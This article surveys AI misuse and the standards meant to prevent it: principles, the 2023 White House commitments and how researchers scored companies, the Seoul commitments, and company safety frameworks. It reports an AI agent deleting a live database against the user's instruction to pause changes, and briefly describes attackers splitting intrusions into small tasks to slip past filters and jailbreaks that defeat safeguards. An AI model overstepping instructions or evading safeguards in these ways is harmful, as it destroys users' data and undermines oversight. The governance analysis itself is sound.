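# Shared standards for preventing AI misuse, and whether common principles become practice

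## What AI misuse is and how a principle becomes a practice

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and standards bodies have agreed on many texts that aim to prevent it, from short declarations to binding laws. The texts have largely overlapping aims, but they differ in how precise they are, who checks compliance and what happens to a company that falls short. Those differences largely determine whether an agreed principle changes anyone's conduct.

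Misuse is deliberate, unlike other ways in which AI does damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, distinguishes it from malfunctions, in which a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, and from systemic risks, which arise from wide use across society. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a typical malfunction. In July 2025 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools, largely on its own) deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. Nobody wanted that outcome, but if an intruder had told the agent to delete the database, the same loss would have been misuse, and the first question would have been who could give the agent orders.

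### The main kinds

Fraud and impersonation are probably the most familiar kind of AI misuse. Criminals clone a voice or fake a video, then pose as an executive or a relative who needs money. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. According to the World Internet Conference, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns since April 2025 in which attackers imitated the voices of senior government officials to gain access to accounts, sensitive information or funds.

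Cyberattackers may use a model to find vulnerabilities (software flaws that let an outsider in), write malicious code or run much of the intrusion. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a break-in, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

For biological and chemical weapons, the evidence comes mostly from tests. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 models had outperformed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of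 biological and chemical misuse, and that users could consistently get around some models' safeguards.

Influence campaigns use models to write propaganda or fake comments in bulk. In an experiment with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda shifted agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda by human authors. Effects outside the laboratory are harder to find. AI providers that investigated these campaigns saw little sign that people widely shared the material.

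Sexual abuse imagery includes fake intimate pictures of real people and sexual images of children. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Labeling a picture as artificial does little to protect the victim, because the picture causes harm even when every viewer knows it is fake.

Nobody knows well how common AI misuse is. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. It recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. But the count includes accidents as well as misuse, software sorts the reports automatically, and press attention can grow faster than harm. The count can also miss misuse, because embarrassed fraud victims often don't report it.

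Companies' own disclosures describe individual cases in more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations involving its model Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in one of them, attackers used Claude to search mobile apps for secrets, a term that usually means passwords and access keys left in the code. Other cases had ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warned that they are not typical, so the collection shows what attackers have tried but not how often.

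### The kinds of shared text

The texts that address these harms come in roughly six kinds.

| Kind of text | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | General aims, with no test of whether anyone has met them | The OECD's AI principles of 2019 |
| Pledge | A named party's public promise to do something | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 |
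| Process standard | Rules for how an organisation runs its work | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation |
| Technical specification | Exact rules for a product or a file format | Content Credentials, a format for recording where an image came from |
| Evaluation method | A procedure for running and scoring a test | An uplift study, which measures how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities |
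| Law | Duties that a state can enforce | The European Union's AI Act |

A rule's precision doesn't depend on its legal force, so a law can be vaguer than a voluntary file format that specifies every byte.

A standard is a written specification that many parties can follow and that a checker can compare conduct or a product against. Process standards and technical specifications both fit that description, and process standards range from general to specific. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies: ISO 31000 covers risk management in any organisation, ISO 14971 applies to medical devices, and IEC 31010 helps organisations choose among techniques for assessing risk. AI has its own process standards, but those in force mainly address narrow systems. Standards bodies largely wrote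 them before there were frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

### The dispute over principles

Doubts about whether shared principles change anything are older than most of these texts. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of principles and guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of them published after 2016, and recorded which values each one invoked. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty to avoid harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Misuse had a modest place in the collection. Some guidelines listed cyberwarfare and malicious hacking under non-maleficence, but in most, harm meant discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury.

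Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines shared broad principles but differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, which issues and actors it applied to and how to carry it out. For instance, different guidelines placed responsibility on developers, designers, "institutions" or industry as a whole.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, drew a harsher conclusion from the same body of guidelines. Their content had come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, and he asked whether AI had the things that make principles work in medicine. He found four of them missing:

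- Common aims. Doctors share the goal of the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies and their employees owe that kind of duty to shareholders.
- Professional norms. Medicine has built up accounts of good conduct over centuries and has revised them after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable shared history.
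- Methods of translation. Ethics committees and professional boards turn medical principles into rulings on actual cases. The methods available to software designers bring values into the discussion during development, but they give little indication of how far the finished system reflects those values.
- Accountability. A negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit. A programmer whom a professional association expels can carry on programming.

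He had some evidence for the last point. A meta-analysis of research on professional conduct found that a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built it into their culture and actively enforced it.

Mittelstadt's argument applies only partly to misuse. Some of it is out of date, since there was no general AI law in 2019 and now there are several. The point about common aims also looks weaker for misuse. "Fairness", one of Mittelstadt's main examples, has several meanings that reasonable people defend, whereas few companies want burglars or extortionists as customers, so misuse ought to be the easier case. But the conflict of interest is still there when companies choose specific safeguards, because safeguards cost money and turn away some paying customers with honest purposes.

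Defenders of principles reply that critics expect the wrong thing from principles, whose role is to settle what later rules must cover. "Do no harm" requires whoever writes the profession's rules to address whether a physician may help a patient to die, though it doesn't decide the answer. Principles can also make existing rules work better. A physician who believes in patient autonomy will check that the patient has understood the treatment, while one who thinks the doctor knows best may be content with a signature on the consent form. Mittelstadt concedes some of this for medicine, where principles supplied a common language for identifying bad practice, even though clinicians seldom cite them in everyday decisions. The two positions are compatible, because a principle can determine what the rules must cover and people still have to write and enforce them.

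### Six steps from principle to practice

That remaining work breaks down into six steps:

1. A specific requirement: what someone must do or prevent.
2. A measurable criterion: the result that counts as meeting the requirement.
3. An assigned duty: the person or organisation that has to meet it.
4. A working safeguard: a measure that makes misuse harder, such as a filter or an account check.
5. Evidence that the safeguard works.
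6. A consequence if it does not.

Steps five and six, verification and enforcement, are easily confused. Verification means finding out whether a party did what it promised, and enforcement means imposing consequences when it did not. A regulator that can fine a company but can't see its test results can punish only the failures that happen to come to light. Outside testers with full access may find and publish serious failures, but without enforcement powers they can't impose consequences.

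Hardly anyone disagrees with the principle that models should not help attackers break into computer systems, but nobody could say whether a given model complies, because the principle doesn't define "help". Attackers look for vulnerabilities, and so do the people who repair them. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, a skill that both attackers and defenders can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a model which refuses everything related to hacking would hamper defenders. A specific requirement therefore has to state which kinds of help are allowed, and to whom. It might forbid the model to write working attack code for a system that the user has shown no right to test, and allow wider access for security teams whose identity the company has checked.

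A measurable criterion defines that line in numbers. To use illustrative figures, a company could assemble 1,000 harmful requests, many of them disguised, and require that the model assist with no more than ten. It would also need to limit how many honest requests the model wrongly refuses, or a model that refused everything would pass. The choice of test matters as much as the number. In 2025 one AI system placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking competition but solved no challenges in a professional one, so an assessor could have called it strong or weak depending on the contest. Some companies apply their strictest requirements only to models that reach a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stated safeguards.

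Several companies may share responsibility for preventing misuse of an AI model. The developer trains the model, a cloud company may run it, and another business may build it into a product and deal with the customers. The World Internet Conference argues that each should be responsible for what it actually controls. The cloud company can close an account, for example, but only the developer can retrain the original model. This principle is harder to apply to open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who downloads them can alter the model and remove its safeguards. A duty on the developer therefore has to take effect before release, because the developer has little control afterwards.

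Safeguards usually have several layers. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, check who holds an account and watch for suspicious patterns of use. One layer is rarely enough, partly because attackers tend to split an operation into small technical tasks. A request to list the open ports on a server looks harmless by itself, and a filter that examines one message at a time may miss an attack spread over hundreds. The operations in Anthropic's September collection got far enough for its investigators to find them, which suggests that the earlier layers let at least part of the activity through.

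Evidence that these layers work can come from the developer's own tests, from outsiders who try to defeat the safeguards, or from an audit. Figures from ordinary operation are harder to interpret. If a company bans twice as many accounts for hacking as it did the year before, there may be more attackers, or the company may have become better at spotting them. Tests under known conditions avoid that ambiguity if the testers try as hard as a real attacker would and someone other than the developer can see the results.

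Consequences can range from an order to repair the safeguard by a set date to the loss of a certificate or contract, a delayed release or a fine. This end of the chain is weak at present. The World Internet Conference assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and near misses. Those figures cover governments, not companies. Casper and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that developers will not adopt them without stronger incentives and accountability. They consider the science of preventing child sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature, and see the main obstacles as limited standardisation, limited adoption and safeguards that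 users can remove too easily.

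## The White House commitments of 2023 and how well companies kept them

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House about how they would develop AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House document that contains the full text, calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

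### What the companies promised

Five of the eight commitments bear directly on misuse.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by staff and outside experts, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks among others | Whether the company published an account of its tests, but not how hard the testers tried |
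| Sharing information | To "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to join a forum on safety standards | Who belongs to the forum, but not what members tell each other |
| Protecting model weights | To limit access to staff who need it, watch for insider threats and store unreleased weights securely | Almost nothing without the company's help |
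| Inviting outside reports of flaws | To offer bounties or prizes for reporting weaknesses, or to add AI systems to an existing bounty programme | Whether a programme exists and what it covers |
| Marking AI-made content | Watermarks or records of origin for audio and images, with tools to detect them | Whether generated files carry the marks |

The other three commitments cover public reports on major new models, research on risks to society, and the use of AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. The reports are also relevant to preventing misuse, because companies promised to include the safety evaluations they could responsibly publish.

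Outsiders could most easily check the promises that depend on publicity, such as bounties, which researchers have to know about, and watermarks, which other people have to be able to detect. But even these promises came with no measure of success. The testing commitment likewise calls for a "detailed" regime without setting a minimum number of testers, hours or attacks, and none of the eight commitments requires a company to withhold a model that performs badly.

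The scope was also narrow at first. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, the July text applied it only to models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this allowed a company to release a new model as capable as GPT-4 without testing it. In September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The new wording also covered companies behind the frontier, whose models may still be useful for fraud.

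### How researchers scored the companies

The White House created no mechanism for monitoring the commitments, so outsiders had to ask the companies about their progress. After a year, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original companies, and six replied. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) describes welcome progress with big caveats, reporting that companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking but that it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed. Emails published by the Brennan Center for Justice (2025) show that its researchers asked Amazon's press office in December 2024 for a statement on the company's progress.

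Wang and colleagues assessed all 16 companies much more systematically. They turned excerpts from the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, two to seven for each commitment, and wrote criteria for each indicator. To earn the point for empowering a trust and safety team, for example, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had the resources and authority to deal with risks.

The researchers counted only documents that the company itself had released by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected each company's policies, technical reports and blog posts, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship. They gave a score of 1 if they found enough public evidence that the company had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they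 found too little or none.

Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call that substantial agreement, but about half the final answers were yes, so random guessing would have produced agreement around half the time, and the actual figure is roughly midway between that and perfect agreement. The team attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, which a company could also exploit when judging itself.

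The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied almost as widely:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
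| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Testing before release | 3 | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Inviting outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

The 92% average for content marking overstates how well companies did, because half of them had no flagship model that produced audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks by default. The other eight averaged about 84%, still the best result for any commitment. The average across the other four misuse commitments is only 38%.

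The 53% score for information sharing looks respectable largely because every company earned a point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only companies to document red-teaming for every risk the White House had listed.

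The companies had agreed to reward outside reports of flaws, either by setting up a new bounty programme or by including AI in an existing one, but Wang and colleagues scored these options as two separate indicators. Google therefore got only half marks, although it had kept its promise by extending its existing programme to generative AI. Eight of the 16 companies met at least one indicator, so the average under the original wording would be 50% instead of 34%.

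The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership itself earned two of the 30 points, which explains at most seven percentage points of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories, most of which belong to the forum, already worked in ways that suited the commitments. If so, their high scores are weak evidence that signing changed their behaviour. For instance, every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps advertise the models.

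Supporters can point to benefits that compliance scores don't measure. Several people told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that voluntary commitments were a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see how possible rules worked in practice.

### Scoring one commitment: model weights

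Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or account checks, so this commitment matters a great deal for misuse. Wang and colleagues divided it into three questions:

1. Does the company have security controls specifically for its model weights?
2. Does it have a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model, that covers its models or AI services?
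3. Does it restrict access to the weights to staff who need it for their jobs?

General cloud security was not enough for the first point, and limits on access to data or code were not enough for the third.

Anthropic scored two out of three. It had described controls to protect weights, including a requirement that two people approve certain actions, and its safety policy referred to an insider risk programme. Anthropic missed the third point because the policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to weights.

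Google scored one out of three. Wang and colleagues found no information about weight security or insider threat detection for its Gemini models, but gave it a point for limiting access to necessary personnel. Cohere had published a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure but received no points, on the grounds that infrastructure is not the same as weights. It is hard to see from the published reasons why the two companies got different results.

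Meta scored zero on the commitment to secure unreleased model weights. It had announced an intention to detect insider threats, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had followed through, and no description of weight security for its Llama models. However, Meta publishes the weights of its flagship, Llama 3.3, so the commitment applied to that model only before release, when the weights could still have been stolen.

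OpenAI and Microsoft also scored two, and Amazon one. Palantir got all three points by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Without those points, the average falls from 23% to about 17%, the figure in Wang and colleagues' summary. The remaining ten companies scored zero.

### Disclosing a practice and having it

A company that scored zero for weight security may still protect its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept their commitments without publishing the evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had mostly not promised to publish any.

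A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice when companies that have it usually announce it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies have a bug bounty that covers AI, half have an insider threat programme, and none lies about either. If 95% of the companies with a bounty announce it, a silent company has only about a 5% chance of having one. If just 10% of those with an insider threat programme announce it, a silent company still has about a 47% chance of having one, close to the 50% we started with.

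The study's low scores on bounties are therefore fairly good evidence of inaction. Apple, for example, had a public bounty programme that excluded its AI models. There are exceptions even here, such as Cohere, which mentioned an invitation-only programme but got no credit because it had published too little for anyone to judge what the programme did.

The zeros for weight security are much weaker evidence. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all offer related security services to their customers, and Salesforce's include insider threat detection. At least one of them probably used such tools internally, but they got no points because they had not clearly stated that they applied them to their own AI models.

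Scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues relied on what companies had written about themselves, and nobody inspected the controls that Anthropic or OpenAI described, so a company could gain a point by describing a weak safeguard well. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the child protection point for working with two child safety organisations, although its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it.

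Companies have a legitimate reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed description of their defences would help a thief, but that doesn't justify complete silence. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three weight security indicators, which suggests that others could reveal more without much danger. A company could safely announce that it has an insider threat programme, for example, though readers would learn little about whether the programme works.

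A better arrangement for security is to let an independent assessor see the details in confidence and publish only the conclusion. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it uses independent assessors for its cybersecurity and makes their attestations available. But the assessment has to cover the protection of model weights. Cohere cited SOC 2, a common audit report on a company's general security controls, and Wang and colleagues gave the company no credit because SOC 2 was not specific to model weights. Until assessors examine weight protection directly, the 23% average is better read as a measure of how much companies disclose than of how safe their models are from theft.

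### After the change of administration

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but this did not cancel the commitments, because they were the companies' own promises. They did lose the backing of the Biden administration, which had undertaken to keep reminding companies of their responsibilities.

Within weeks, Anthropic removed the commitments from its website. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* credits the discovery to The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. Separate commitments on sexual abuse imagery stayed on the site. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). By late August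 2025 the 2023 commitments were back on Anthropic's list, but the same page linked its descriptions of the company's practices to other pledges. Changes to a web page are poor evidence of changes in practice, but outsiders had little other evidence.

AI companies have continued to make voluntary promises to the White House, and six signed a new accord with President Trump in September 2026. The companies that made the 2023 commitments said they intended them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Some regulation has since arrived, and Anthropic now has a separate framework for complying with a California law, SB 53, and other rules. The 2023 text does not specify who decides whether such laws cover enough of the same issues for the commitments to lapse.

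## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks companies wrote

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included large American developers such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20.

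Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments required companies to withhold a dangerous model, at least on paper. Each company promised to state in advance what level of risk it would consider intolerable and, in the words of the UK government's announcement, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below that level.

### What the Seoul text requires

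The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, documents explaining how they would manage severe risks, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would:

- assess the risks of its frontier models, including misuse, before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training;
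- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards;
- explain how it would choose safeguards to keep risks below those thresholds;
- describe what it would do if a model reached a threshold;
- report publicly on how it was carrying all this out, and share more sensitive details with governments or other trusted bodies.

The companies also reaffirmed practices from the White House commitments, such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

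The Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which is more than the White House had asked for. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and the text does not define "severe". Companies also commit to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and compliance, "if at all", so a company could comply by reporting that no outsider takes part. The text names no body to check the frameworks and no penalty for failing to publish one.

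### From a threat to a decision

A safety framework mostly concerns models that do not exist yet. The company can't know exactly what they will be able to do, so it makes conditional promises: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain safeguards in place. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. A typical framework has six parts:

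1. A threat scenario, which describes how someone could use a model to cause severe harm.
2. A capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make that scenario realistic.
3. Evaluations, which test how close a model is to the threshold.
4. Required safeguards for a model that reaches it.
5. A decision rule, which determines who may approve the model and on what conditions.
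6. Reporting, to staff, governments or the public.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July applies these steps to biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the more basic threshold if it can "significantly help" people with only basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches a separate threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

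Neither threshold comes with a test or a pass mark, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached one. Its experience with biology helps explain why. In a post on the February 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model that answers biology questions well may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic also supported a trial involving practical laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

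Anthropic dealt with this uncertainty by acting as if its models might have crossed the threshold. In May 2025, it activated safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it has promised to maintain or improve. Classifiers, which are smaller models that screen text, block dangerous requests and answers, though trusted users, such as some researchers, can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and has security controls that make its models' weights harder to steal. But Anthropic will struggle to persuade rivals or governments to act while it isn't sure its own model is dangerous.

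The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report on which the decision is based.

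Anthropic publishes its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. At least 200 employees see the full version. The public version may have redactions, which the company must disclose. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger this review, although the trust can request one. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were good.

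OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a stricter decision rule, with two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capabilities until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough for that level. But here too, insiders apply the rule. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

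### What twelve frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks. METR looked for nine elements it had earlier found in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table shows how many frameworks contained each element in the March 2025 edition and in the latest edition, from December 2025.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
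|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | 12 |

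All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, but only seven state an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing. The omission in the other five is serious because a threshold offers no protection if a superficial test makes a dangerous model look harmless. For example, a tester may ask a question once and record that the model failed, while a determined attacker would try a hundred times, give the model better tools and train it further.

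The Seoul commitments mention halting both development and deployment. According to METR's lists, only six companies' frameworks had conditions for both, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. These were also the only frameworks that contained all nine elements. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment only, Magic and Nvidia had them for development only, and Cohere had neither.

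Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no capability thresholds by METR's count. They did not necessarily break their promise, because the Seoul text also allows companies to define thresholds by estimated risk, by the safeguards in place or by where a model will be used. METR's counts also record only whether an element is present, so "we will consider stopping" and "we will stop" could both count as conditions for halting, even though a company could keep the first promise without stopping anything.

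Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common threats in the frameworks. METR lists fraud as a threat in none of them, and only Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation. The main reason is that most companies limit their frameworks to very severe harm. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies have other policies for more ordinary crimes, but those policies lack the thresholds and decision rules of a safety framework.

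Even where two frameworks cover the same threat, their thresholds can be hard to compare. These are some of the definitions for biological weapons, which in several cases also cover chemical, radiological or nuclear ones:

| Framework | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do | Stated point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
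| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | People with medium skills, such as a science education | Develop and deliver a known threat | None in the definition |
| G42 | A person with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon | None in the definition |

A science graduate might count as a "novice" under OpenAI's framework and a "medium-skilled actor" under Microsoft's. Microsoft's High level also covers models that give an expert meaningful help with a novel threat, whereas OpenAI's corresponding threshold is Critical and applies to highly dangerous novel threats. So two companies could test equally capable models, report their results honestly and still announce different levels.

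The point of comparison probably matters more than the labels. Suppose 1% of novices could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 20% could do it with the best rival model already on the market, and 22% could do it with a new model. The new model adds 21 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only two over its rival. If companies always measured against the latest rival, each new model could look nearly harmless while the total danger kept growing. OpenAI avoids this problem by measuring against a fixed date.

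Companies also differ in how they decide that a model has reached a threshold. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft describes its levels in words and leaves the classification to judgment. A published score gives outsiders something definite to check. But Anthropic's trouble with biology tests suggests that a model may pass a benchmark long before it makes an attack realistic. A company that finds its threshold too sensitive may also raise it. Descriptions like Microsoft's avoid false precision but give the company more room to reach the conclusion it prefers.

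In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had issued related documents, but METR did not include either company among the twelve it compared. xAI's first version was a draft dated 20 February 2025, after the Paris summit. The December edition still compared the same twelve companies, which suggests that the deadline put little pressure on companies once it had passed.

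### How companies have revised their frameworks

The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why. Some flexibility is necessary, because language models in 2023 were mainly chat programs, and a framework written for them would have missed much of what an agent can do today. But companies are rewriting rules that they themselves have to follow, so outsiders have to work out whether a change corrects a mistake or drops a requirement the company found inconvenient.

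When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, it disclosed several shortfalls, which its website still lists (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale before a model reached a threshold. The new version of the policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with a requirement for informal estimates.

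A three-day delay hardly matters, and Anthropic argued that the short interval had forced its teams to rush. The safety margin mattered more because it was meant to keep a model from becoming dangerous between tests. Anthropic said that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. That may well be true, but it means the company had made a promise it did not know how to keep. Outsiders know about these problems only because Anthropic disclosed them, and a company that never checked its own compliance would have had no such problems to report.

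In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that the security standard had to protect against. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that its biological scenario involved many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible for this threat, but the timing shows the weakness of a standard that a company sets for itself. Anthropic could change the requirement just as it came into force, without persuading anyone outside the company.

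The largest revision came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, explains that the new version removed this language. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors, such as maintaining ASL-3, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop theft by a state is now among the recommendations. The new version also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, which the earlier policy had covered, from its list of threats, along with cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had not made a formal category. The policy does not explain these removals.

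The revision also added the Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Williams and Freund initially disliked the update but came to see it more positively, partly because the reports cover some models Anthropic uses internally and explain why it decided to go ahead. They also note that existing safeguards stayed in place. Their main reservation about the new measures is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

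OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. METR's March 2025 edition listed it among the threats in OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI's April 2025 revision left it out of the categories that require testing and safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that OpenAI had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation to its framework by December. Political propaganda could therefore trigger safeguards under Google DeepMind's framework but not under OpenAI's.

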